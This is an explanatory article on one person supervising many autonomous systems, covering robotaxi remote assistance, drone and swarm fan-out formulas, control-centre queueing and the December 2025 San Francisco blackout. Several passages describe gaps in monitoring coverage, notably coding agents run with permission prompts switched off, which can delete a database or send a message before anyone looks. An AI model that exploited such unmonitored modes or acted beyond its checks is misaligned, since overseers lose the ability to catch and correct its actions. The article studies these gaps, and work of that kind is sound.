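# Human supervision of many autonomous systems at once, and what monitoring schemes fail to cover

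## What it means to supervise many autonomous systems at once

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it work, and corrects or stops it, while a computer handles the moment-to-moment control. Power stations and aircraft on autopilot have run this way for decades. Newer examples are driverless cars, drones that fly a route by themselves, and AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that take actions themselves, such as running commands or sending messages. Each such vehicle, drone or agent is a unit, and the person who oversees units and may advise, correct or stop them is the supervisor. Increasingly, one supervisor, or one room of them, oversees many units.

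### The supervisor's work

The term "supervisory control" comes from ordinary management. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a US National Research Council workshop report, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compared the computer to a manager's staff, who turn general directives into detailed actions and then condense the results into a summary for the manager. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also "closes the loop", meaning that it senses the world, acts, senses the result and acts again, with only blanket authorisation from the human supervisor.

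A simple example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. A nuclear plant is a more complex example. In an extreme fault, an electronic trigger makes the safety system insert the control rods and inject coolant, and the operators take the follow-up actions. The operators manage lesser faults entirely themselves.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps:

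1. Plan what the machine should do.
2. Instruct the computer.
3. Monitor the execution and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene where the automatic control falls short.
5. Learn from the experience, so as to plan better.

Monitoring and adjusting repeat at very short intervals, while the lessons of one operation reach the next plan only after a long delay. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* adds a sixth function, diagnosing the problem, between monitoring and intervening. This matters because a person who takes over without knowing what has gone wrong may well make it worse. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* makes the similar point that the operator has to estimate the machine's state and judge whether it needs help before intervening.

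One supervisor with a computer can serve many lower-level control systems, and the 1984 report recommends this fanning out as a proven principle of organisation. According to the report, however, the supervisor cannot know of every event in the system and might not be able to digest all the relevant facts even with access to them. A good system therefore has to select information for the supervisor, raise alerts and suggest courses of action. The layers between the person and the process save effort in normal operation, but in abnormal operation they make it very hard for the supervisor to establish what state the system is in.

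This fits poorly with the usual reason for keeping a person involved. Engineers in 1984 believed that people handled non-routine situations far better than computers, partly because nobody could write down the goals and equations for such cases. Computers have since taken over many non-routine tasks, so the belief needs checking for each kind of unit. Where it still holds, the person has to step in just when the system is hardest to understand.

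### Four jobs that look alike

"Human oversight" can refer to any of four jobs. They differ mainly in who has to notice the trouble.

| Job | Who notices the trouble | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | The supervisor | Watches units all the time and decides when to step in |
| On-demand assistance | The unit | Answers a request with information, advice or an approval |
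| Remote operation | Either | Steers, flies or types in place of the unit's own software |
| Emergency stopping | Either, or an automatic trigger | Halts the unit or sends it to a safer state |

The vocabulary for supervising autonomous systems is most developed for road vehicles. *The work organization in teleoperated driving* (Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler, 2024) takes its terms from SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation. In remote assistance, the person works on the plan by marking waypoints, choosing a path, or telling the car what an object is. In remote driving, the person does some or all of the steering and acceleration in real time, typically at low speed. Remote driving occupies one person per vehicle for as long as it lasts, so it cannot be the normal way to run a large fleet. The paper also describes remote monitoring, in which the person only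 observes but can switch to assisting or driving. In practice, people move between these modes often and quickly.

Remote staff can assist autonomous vehicles without monitoring them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the robotaxi company's remote staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles. They answer requests from the driving software, so a car that misjudges its situation and sends no request gets no help. A request also does not help if the car does not wait for the answer. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco that struck a pedestrian and sent a crash alert to its operations centre. Staff there could have helped only if the car had stayed still, but its software had misdiagnosed the crash, and it began to pull over without waiting for a reply, dragging the person trapped underneath.

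Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, also disputes the line between assistance and operation. The companies argue, roughly, that a person without a steering wheel is not driving. Koopman replies that remote staff may have to judge whether a light is red or whether a shape in the road is a person, and that a wrong judgement can kill someone whatever equipment they use. The companies answer that the car's software checks the advice. All seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned in 2026 said their software would ignore dangerous advice, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

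Two incidents count against that assurance. Koopman reports that in January 2024 a Waymo car ran a red light on a remote worker's incorrect command, and a moped rider with a green light fell; there were no reports of injuries. The senator's office cites a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that another Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that the software does not catch every bad answer, so on-demand assistance can cause harm as well as prevent it.

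A stopped unit can be a hazard, so emergency stopping is not as simple a job as it looks. After a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in early 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got in and drove the car away. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) says that, of Waymo's remote staff, only the Event Response Team, which works from the United States, could move a stopped vehicle.

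Writers on automation often sort these arrangements by where the person stands relative to the control loop. With a human in the loop, the unit cannot take an action until a person approves it or carries it out. With a human on the loop, the unit acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene, and people learn of the action afterwards or not at all. The labels fit single actions better than whole systems. When a robotaxi sends a question about a closed road and waits for an answer, it has a person in the loop for that question. Under on-demand assistance, it has nobody in or on the loop while it drives between questions. A company can truthfully say that humans support its fleet around the clock even though the fleet operates mostly with humans out of the loop.

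### A support centre, a map and a row of terminals

When a robotaxi requests help, a remote worker receives images and sometimes sound from the scene. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) likens this to phoning a friend. The worker can explain an odd road closure, identify an object or propose a path, and the car's software then decides whether to use the answer. Companies differ in what they let remote staff do. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Markey that staff at the self-driving truck company Aurora can give information and advice but cannot drive a truck remotely. According to May Mobility's reply, which the senator published with Interiano's, its staff can only suggest manoeuvres or approve ones the vehicle proposes. Tesla lets its remote staff take control and drive at up to 10 miles per hour.

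If nobody answers its call for help, an Aurora truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Several other companies told the senator something similar: a car that loses timely contact goes into what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling off to the side of the road. The senator's office objects that this assumes the car can do so without help. The objection is fair, since the car may have called for help because it could not work out how to proceed.

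Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a shift from flying single aircraft by hand to supervising several semi-autonomous ones, and lays out the operator's work as a flow of tasks. The operator typically sees a map showing each aircraft's position, route, height and remaining battery, and perhaps video from one aircraft at a time. The operator can move a waypoint, order an aircraft to hold, or send it home. Flying one by hand may be possible, but it takes attention away from the others.

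An aircraft may stop receiving commands because its operator is busy or because the radio link has failed. If the operator is busy, the aircraft normally continues on its planned route. If the link has failed, it follows a routine programmed before take-off, commonly to wait, return to its launch point or land. Unlike a car, it can't pull over to wait. A multirotor can hover only until its battery runs low, and a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep circling.

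A software engineer starts several AI agents, gives each a task in the same project and switches between them. Unlike with older software, the engineer has not specified the steps. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes a process, which executes a program, from an agent, which pursues a goal and generates its course of action along the way. Tasks can take hours or days, so the engineer's role shifts from issuing commands to supervising.

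The engineer sees a window or list entry for each agent, with its messages, the commands it has run and the code changes it proposes. The engineer can answer a question, add an instruction, interrupt the agent or discard its changes. Some tools also show a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. The agent waits for an answer, which usually does no harm beyond the lost time, but the lost time gives the engineer a reason to switch the prompts off. This puts the agent in a low-supervision mode, in which it acts with few or no checks by people or automated reviewers. The agent then works at the same pace when the engineer is away. By the time anyone looks at the window, it may be too late to undo a deleted database or a sent message.

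### Why organisations want more units per person

The main reason to have one person supervise many systems is money. A robotaxi with a safety driver inside, as Koopman notes, needs as many drivers as a taxi, so it saves no labour. Savings begin when one person serves several vehicles. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars. Staff are also scarce because not everybody qualifies. Aurora asks applicants for at least five years of driving history and a clean record, trains them, and then has to fill 12-hour day and night shifts. An engineer using coding agents is limited by the length of their own working day.

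In every case, attention limits how many systems one person can supervise. Foster observes that a person can supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, so the problem becomes choosing which agents to look at and when an agent should pause and ask. The number of units one person can handle before performance falls is called fan-out, and people have tried to calculate it.

### Can the person act in time, and does the scheme see everything?

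Whether a person can act well and in time depends on the job as well as the person. Grabbe and colleagues borrow older estimates of human error, which put the chance of a mistake somewhere between 1 and 30 in 100 when an operator intervenes in a manoeuvre or chooses between alternative paths. They then work through an example. Suppose a vehicle fails every 20 minutes on average and each failure takes 5 minutes to fix, while the operator fails on average every 60 minutes. If the journey needs both to work, the mean time between failures for the pair is

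1 / (1/20 + 1/60 + 5/(20 × 60)) ≈ 14 minutes.

The vehicle and operator together fail more often than the vehicle alone. The inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration, and real robotaxis do far better than one failure every 20 minutes. The structure of the calculation matters more than these numbers, because an operator who has to get every handover right adds another possible point of failure. An operator who acts as a true backup, so that the journey continues if either the vehicle or the operator works, would reduce downtime, but according to the paper, operating concepts so far do not provide for this.

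Coverage is the share of units, actions and modes that a scheme monitors, and a scheme can cover every unit while missing some actions or modes. Suppose an engineer has four coding agents on screen, three of which ask for approval before each command while the fourth runs with prompts switched off. The engineer can see all four agents, but the approvals cover none of the fourth agent's actions, and a risk assessment that examined only the setting with prompts would not apply to it. Robotaxis raise the same problem on a larger scale. A log of remote assistance sessions covers the times a car called for help, but gives little information about the times a car should have called and did not.

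## How many units one person can watch

Fan-out, the number of units one person can supervise at once, depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a unit performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor spends on it each time it needs attention. If a delivery robot runs well for 10 minutes between instructions and each instruction takes 2 minutes, its supervisor has 10 minutes in every 12 for other robots.

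### The basic formula

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which they call robot attention demand:

attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

A robot that somebody steers by joystick has almost no neglect time, so its attention demand is close to 1 and it keeps one person fully busy. The delivery robot has a demand of 2/12, or one sixth. Six such robots would take up all of the person's time, so fan-out is 1 divided by the attention demand:

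fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) illustrate the "plus one" in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. While one robot runs unattended, the supervisor can serve as many others as its neglect time allows. If each robot has 10 minutes of neglect time and needs 2 minutes of interaction, the supervisor can serve five others, for a total of six robots.

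One supervisor can handle at most six robots, because six robots at 2 minutes each fill the whole 12-minute cycle. Utilisation, the share of the supervisor's time that the units take up, is then 100%. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones), cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, the supervisor can spend 8.4 minutes of each cycle on the delivery robots, which is enough for four.

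Neglect time also depends on how the operator gives instructions and on the robot's surroundings. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes, repeatedly pulled them away for set periods to do arithmetic or guide a second robot, and recorded how far the neglected robot's progress fell. After 30 seconds of neglect, progress was at or near zero if the student had been steering by joystick or had told the robot only what to do at the next junction. If the student had laid out a series of waypoints, the robot was still making about 40% of its best possible progress. More clutter and more junctions would shorten neglect time.

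The number of robots one person can run also depends on the level of performance the designer requires. A higher standard means returning to each robot sooner and running fewer of them, so a fan-out figure means little without the performance level behind it. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, since it takes longer to reach the point where it gets stuck. Its fan-out then rises even though it gets less done. They also warn that performance at a given moment can mislead, since a robot closing fast on its target may be heading into a dead end. Similarly, an engineer might think a coding agent that is writing a lot of code is safe to leave alone for an hour, when it is working from a wrong assumption and needed correcting after five minutes.

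### Adding the time units spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell object that the basic formula leaves out the time a unit spends needing help and not getting it. People can work on only one complex problem at a time, so if two drones need new routes at once, one of them waits. Their revised formula adds waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

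If each delivery robot waits 3 minutes on average before its supervisor attends to it, fan-out is 10 / (2 + 3) + 1 = 3, half the original six. The first minute of waiting reduces fan-out the most, from six to 4.3.

In this model, a unit waits either because the supervisor is busy with another or because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs attention, which can happen through overload or boredom. A supervisor who turns to a new unit also has to work out where it is, what it was doing and what has gone wrong. Cummings and Mitchell count that time as part of the interaction, because the supervisor is already attending to the unit. They could not measure it separately, because mouse clicks showed when a person turned to a drone but not when the person understood its situation.

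They tested the model on 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to strike air defences, in two 30-minute sessions with either 7 or 13 events that forced a change of plan. Three people used each of four displays:

- a table of times and targets;
- a visual timeline of the same information;
- a timeline that also flagged busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule;
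- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits that went unnoticed averaged 264 seconds. Typically the person had forgotten to fire and left a drone circling, or had let one fly into a threat area. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of the total delay in sessions with few changes of plan and 72% in those with many. Including the measured delays in the formula lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The smallest drop, 36%, occurred with the software that fired by itself, which should have left people with the least to do.

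The display that recommended changes backfired. When its users had no urgent task, they kept rearranging the schedule to remove the busy periods it predicted, and they lost track of what the drones were doing.

With three people per display, the percentages are rough. The finding that failing to notice caused more delay than queueing is more believable, because the gap between the two was so large. The formula is also hard to use for planning. Waiting time grows as units are added, so a figure that Cummings and Mitchell measured with four drones does not apply to someone with eight. They present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

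### Watching simulated cars

Earlier estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), a journal article on an experiment at Coventry University. It attributes the spread to most studies having combined watching with fixing problems, which takes longer in some tasks than in others. The experiment therefore tested only watching.

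Twenty-four people each watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine self-driving cars, for 15 minutes per fleet. Each car appeared as a video in a section of one large screen, with a coloured border showing the car's own estimate of risk, a text message explaining why it had stopped, and a timer showing how long it had been stopped. The cars stopped often, for about 20 seconds on average. Some stops were longer and designed to tempt participants to act, such as when a car requested help or stayed put after the light turned green. Participants could not drive the cars, only hand them to a separate remote operator.

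According to Coventry University's press release *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), people in the study took 13 seconds on average to respond. They did best with about five cars, and performance held steady between five and seven. Performance "dropped considerably" at nine, according to the press release, but according to the article's abstract, people coped with temporary surges of up to nine without significant loss. Performance at nine may have been visibly worse without the drop being statistically significant, but neither account settles this. Both support five to seven as a working range for this task.

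The conditions were busier than a real shift. Each car produced a tempting stop about every 10 minutes, so someone with nine cars faced about 13 in a quarter of an hour. We can learn little from a 15-minute trial at that rate about how someone would perform in the seventh hour of a quiet night. The result also does not apply directly to Waymo's ratio of roughly 40 cars per remote worker on duty, because those workers answer requests and do not watch the cars.

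With only three cars, some participants called for the remote operator too often. By the fan-out formula this should not happen, since having fewer units only gives the supervisor more free time. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) examines why people in the same experiment intervened unnecessarily. The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to act, whether or not it was in trouble (the correlation was 0.83). Stops to pick up or drop off passengers, which averaged 45 seconds, accounted for 54% of unnecessary interventions. Bogg and Birrell attribute these interventions to a preference for acting over waiting and discomfort at watching something unfinished. Their analysis does not separate the fleets by size, but it fits the three-car result, since someone with few other cars to watch has more time to worry about a stationary one.

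A car's border normally turned amber after 10 seconds at a standstill, but Bogg and Birrell also removed this cue in the last event of each trial. People then called for the operator more often, both when the car needed help and when it did not, although the researchers had expected them to miss more cars that needed help. The amber border had apparently reassured people that the car had detected that it was stopped.

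Participants relied heavily on the cars' messages. They provided help 92% of the time when a car requested it and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. The five-to-seven figure may therefore hold only for cars that usually assess their own condition correctly. A supervisor who had to catch the car's mistakes without such messages would probably manage fewer.

### Scaling up from four drones to ten

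Aerospace America describes a study of drone supervision by NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology. The researchers flew five drones at once, with each supervisor watching only one, and then simulated one supervisor watching several. They also showed operators static mock-ups of a control screen scaled up to 10 vehicles. The operators said watching 10 vehicles would significantly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from 4 to 10 "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface.

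This is weaker evidence than the Coventry experiment, because it rests on what operators said about still images, not on how they performed with 10 moving aircraft. It does not justify the conclusion, drawn by a consultant who attended the presentation, that more than four aircraft would be problematic. Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA researchers, said that the results may not apply to every kind of drone operation, since a pipeline inspection and a passenger flight place different demands on the person on the ground.

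The operators said more firmly that they could not monitor several vehicles at once and would need automation to handle the routine parts of a mission, leaving them free for emergencies. In an earlier NASA presentation, *Multi-UAS HITL*, Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018) similarly conclude that the number of aircraft one person can support depends largely on the automation and the task load.

NASA has since taken part in a simulation with Wisk Aero, which is developing autonomous aircraft, in which one supervisor oversaw three aircraft among conventional traffic. The researchers measured response times, delays, workload and situational awareness, according to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*. Aerospace Testing International reports that the simulation showed one person can manage three aircraft. Three was Wisk's target, so the simulation could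 test that number but not find the maximum. There is no agreed number yet. Lacher (2025), in a white paper published by NASA, reports that a working group on flights with few operators and many aircraft wanted more research and testing before anyone recommended how to integrate them safely into shared airspace.

### Commanding a swarm

The claim that one person can supervise 100 robots seems to contradict these figures. It comes from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which tested swarms of ground robots and drones in mock towns on military training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams and colleagues (2023) estimated the commander's workload from five components. The estimates frequently exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

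The commander directed the 100 robots as a group rather than watching each one. Adams explains in an Oregon State University account that the commander picks a "play" for the swarm and makes small adjustments to it, much as an American football quarterback does. The robots' software turns the play into movements for each robot. A play takes the commander about as much thought for 30 robots as for 10, so the work grows with the number of plays and changes of plan. ZME Science reports that overload often came when the commander had to devise new tactics or reassign tasks, and that the number of robots mattered less.

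Each group now counts as one unit in the formula. If a commander splits 100 robots into five groups, each of which runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the robots count as five units. This also reconciles the swarm result with the older findings that IEEE Spectrum describes, in which adding ground robots raised the operator's workload and often lowered performance.

The drawback is that the commander knows little about any one robot. This is tolerable when the mission can succeed despite losing some of them. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) gives the example of rescue robots searching earthquake rubble, where the operator can follow the ones making progress and ignore any that get stuck. In traffic, however, a robot that misbehaves may hurt somebody. A robotaxi company could still use plays, for example by ordering every car in a district to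 avoid a flooded road, but it would also need some way to notice any car that drives into the water. Adams calls the swarm work a first step, and "not ... a final solution", in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*.

### Where the formula fails

The basic formula assumes that all units are alike, and averages can mislead when they differ. Suppose three robots have a neglect time of 10 minutes, a fourth has only 1 minute, and all need 2 minutes of interaction. The average neglect time is 7.75 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 4.9, so one supervisor appears able to manage all four. But the fourth robot drops below standard every time the supervisor deals with another. Crandall and colleagues therefore test a mixed team robot by robot, checking whether each one's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to serve the rest of the team. A team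 that passes may still be too much for one supervisor, because supervisors who switch between different kinds of robot also have to remember what each kind can do, as Olsen and Goodrich note, and that lengthens the interaction.

The formula also assumes that units are independent, so that one robot's performance does not affect another's and neither can do the other's job. Crandall and colleagues tested a case where this is not quite true. They measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people, used them to predict how long a team of three robots would take to collect nine goals in a maze, and then had 24 other people supervise the team. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, with the robots that needed the most guidance, people finished much faster than predicted. Because any robot could collect any goal, they made their job easier by stationing the robots in different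 areas and moving whichever was nearest when a goal appeared.

Dependence between units can also make the job impossible for one person. Nickerson and Skiena imagine one operator with three semi-autonomous cars that handle ordinary roads but need a remote driver at every roundabout. Suppose each car needs the driver for 2 minutes in every 12. The formula allows six cars, but two cars that reach roundabouts together need two drivers. If the operator can control the spacing, careful planning solves the problem. If traffic controls it, Nickerson and Skiena conclude that the cars have to go through the city one at a time. Cars that can pull over can wait their turn before entering. Coding agents that work on the same project are also dependent, since correcting one agent's code may break what another has built on it, and the operator then has to deal with that agent too.

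Interaction time increases as units are added. Olsen and Goodrich break an interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing that as a command. With more robots, choosing takes longer, and so does understanding, because the supervisor has more situations to keep in mind. Olsen and Goodrich think understanding is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. If the delivery robots' interaction time rose from 2 to 3 minutes as the fleet grew, the fan-out of six would shrink to 4.3, even before counting the time robots spend waiting for the supervisor.

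Software can send the supervisor to the robot that seems to need help most, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot with a broken wheel. Abandoning it may be best, but software that looks for lack of progress will keep sending the supervisor back to it.

Adding units can also stop being useful before the supervisor reaches their limit. A task with two targets needs at most two robots, however many the supervisor could handle. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo doubt that organisations should aim for the highest fan-out. They had 48 people search for simulated bombs and mines, either alone or in pairs sharing one set of robots. People in pairs each ran over 35% fewer robots than people working alone. In the harder version of the task, they also reported less mental effort and answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander.

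Whetten and colleagues conclude that lower fan-out (fewer units per person) need not mean lower performance. This is true of the team, but the second person added little to the number of mines found. Someone working alone found 28 on average, and a pair found about 30. The researchers attribute the small gain to the easy mines running out. The second person did add spare attention, and a computer simulation by the same researchers suggests that supervisors may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

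## When units call for help: staffing a control centre and surges in demand

Remote staff who answer requests from robotaxis work as a pool, and whoever is free takes the next request. The measure that matters for such a centre is how long a car waits for an answer, which depends on the whole fleet and the whole staff. Fan-out is the wrong measure because it describes one person attending to their own units in turn.

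### The control centre as a queue

Call centres have the same problem, and they plan for it using how often requests arrive, how long each takes to handle, and how many people are on duty. Multiplying the arrival rate by the handling time gives the workload, which is the average number of people the requests keep busy. Dividing the workload by the number of staff gives utilisation.

Waymo has a fleet of 3,000 cars and 70 staff on duty, but it has not published its request rate or handling time, so this example uses invented figures for both. If each car requests help once every 30 minutes, 100 requests arrive every minute. If each request takes half a minute to answer, the workload is 100 × 0.5 = 50 people, and utilisation is 50/70, or 71%.

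Requests arrive unevenly, so now and then all 70 people are busy at once. Agner Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone traffic in the early twentieth century, worked out how often this happens. If *a* is the workload and *c* the number of staff, the Erlang C formula is

chance of waiting = X / (X + Y)

X = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)

Y = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1) / (c−1)!

X is the weight of the situations in which everyone is busy, and Y is the weight of those in which at least one person is free. With 70 staff, of whom 50 are busy on average, about 1 request in 200 has to wait. Those requests wait an average of 1.5 seconds, which is the 30-second handling time divided by the 20 spare staff (70 − 50).

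Pooling the staff is much of the reason so few requests wait. If the company split the fleet into ten groups of 300 cars, each with its own seven people, utilisation would still be 71%. But about one request in three would wait, for 15 seconds on average, because each group would have only two people to spare.

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its agents return to a general pool after each request. It passes a request only to an agent with the right certification, so the pool for a difficult request has fewer than 70 agents.

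Waymo says it plans staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage, which should cover ordinary peaks such as a Friday night. The letter also suggests that the real queue is lighter than the invented one on a normal day, because an exchange with a person typically lasts only seconds and the driving software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before anyone answers. The software no longer lightens the queue in this way if the cars stop and wait for the answer.

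### When the requests have one cause

Erlang's formula assumes that cars request help independently of one another. A power cut, a flood or a faulty software update breaks that assumption by causing correlated demand, in which many cars need help at once for the same reason.

Suppose the power fails in one city, and 1,000 of the 3,000 cars start asking for help every 5 minutes instead of every 30. Those cars now send 200 requests a minute and the other 2,000 still send 67, for a total of 267. The staff can answer only 140 (70 people at two a minute). Erlang's formula has no solution here, because it assumes an unlimited number of callers and so the queue would grow for ever.

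In practice the queue stops growing, because a car that is waiting does not send new requests. Let *w* be the minutes a car spends on each request, including the wait and the half-minute of handling. An affected car drives for 5 minutes and then spends *w* minutes on a request, so it asks once every 5 + *w* minutes. The queue settles when requests arrive as fast as the staff can answer them:

1,000 / (5 + w) + 2,000 / (30 + w) = 140

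This gives *w* ≈ 6.7 minutes, of which 6.2 are waiting. With 140 answers a minute, about 870 cars are waiting at any moment.

If staff answer in order of arrival, about 530 of these cars are in the blacked-out city, where more than half of the cars are standing still. The other 340 or so are in places where nothing has gone wrong. Sharing one pool of staff, which kept things running smoothly on ordinary days, has spread the effects of one city's blackout to the rest of the fleet.

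On a real street, cars waiting at junctions slow the traffic around them, which leads to more stops and more requests for help. The model leaves out this effect.

Doubling the staff on duty to 150 would nearly solve this. Roughly one request in ten would wait, for about 2 seconds. But on a normal day, those people would be busy only a third of the time.

When several units ask the same question, answering them all at once can take less work. If ten coding agents all stop because a shared test server is down, their supervisor can restart the server and tell all ten together instead of answering each one separately.

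### Cars per person

Companies, investors and reporters often compare control centres by the number of cars per remote worker. Waymo's figures for February 2026 give about 43. The Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen (2026) compares this with two Chinese companies, using a newsletter that followed their earnings calls. WeRide reported 40 cars per person for 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and Pony.ai is at 20. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide has one person for every three cars. In late 2023, China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines asking for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis.

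These numbers measure different things. The newsletter got Waymo's 43 by dividing the whole fleet, including any cars that were charging or parked, by the staff on duty. WeRide's 40 is the company's own claim. Chinese regulators set 1:3 in advance as a legal minimum, regardless of how much help the cars would need. The jobs also differ, with some remote workers only answering questions while others watch the cars or talk to passengers.

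Even if everyone counted the same way, the ratio would leave out the request rate and the handling time, and the queue depends on both. In the invented example, 70 people easily handle 3,000 cars that each ask for help every 30 minutes. The same 70 people could not keep up if the cars asked every 20 minutes, or if each request took 45 seconds instead of 30, but the ratio would still be 43. The ratio gives some indication of labour costs, which is what the newsletter was after, and a rising ratio at one company probably does mean that its cars need less help. It gives almost no indication of whether the company could handle a blackout.

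### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Outsiders cannot work out how busy remote staff are because companies withhold the number of times those staff step in. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for this figure, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven refused to give it. Waymo called it a trade secret, adding that the raw number of requests was not material to judging its software and that requests per mile had fallen over time. Instead of a rate, Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. That change shows better software, but it does not show how many interactions the staff handle in total.

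The companies were more open about where their staff work and how long a signal takes to travel.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Reported one-way network delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | No figure |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 from car to staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
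| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | No figure |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Several centres in the United States | 333 at worst |

The senator's office regards these delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but that research concerns a person steering in real time. For a car that has stopped and sent a question, a quarter of a second hardly matters compared with the wait for somebody to pick the question up. Markey had also asked for the average and worst-case wait. Waymo put its average, including the time to review the question and reply, at "a matter of seconds". None of the published letters includes a worst-case wait, which is the number that matters in a blackout.

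About half of Waymo's remote agents are in the Philippines and hold a local driving licence, not an American one. The company trains them on US road rules, retrains all agents every six months and reserves the hardest cases for its American team. Remote staff at the other companies hold US licences, apart from a few at Motional who cannot get one because of a physical disability. The senator's office argues that passing a foreign test is no substitute for passing an American one. It may be right, but it does not compare the two groups' error rates, and nobody outside Waymo has the data to do so.

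### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, some from noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a person to confirm that it should proceed, and waits until someone does. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's own account, says the company adopted these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

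Confirmation requests worked for several hours in this outage too. At about 5 p.m., according to Waymo's filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), the requests began to far exceed their normal volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions where the traffic lights were out. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park cars or call them back to the depot.

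According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of those stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and Waymo's people or others had to retrieve the rest by hand. Waymo fairly cautions that the total includes ordinary traffic hold-ups as well as dark signals, so the number of cars stuck because of the queue is unknown. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars. Waymo also says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

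The city's transport agency, SFMTA, gives a harsher account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It counts 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. It believes the true number was much higher because its staff were too busy to record everything. In seven of the incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

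Three incidents held up the fire department:

- The first crew to reach the substation fire, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo in the way and had to move it so that other crews could get in.
- A stalled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo fully blocked Grant Avenue, near Chinatown, while crews were responding to a working fire. The city had already sent robotaxi companies two messages to avoid the area.

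The first of these happened well before requests surged, so the backlog cannot explain all three. The other two happened during the surge. In both, city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which had its own queue. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor instead began texting Waymo's chief executive the locations of blocked streets at 5:46 p.m.

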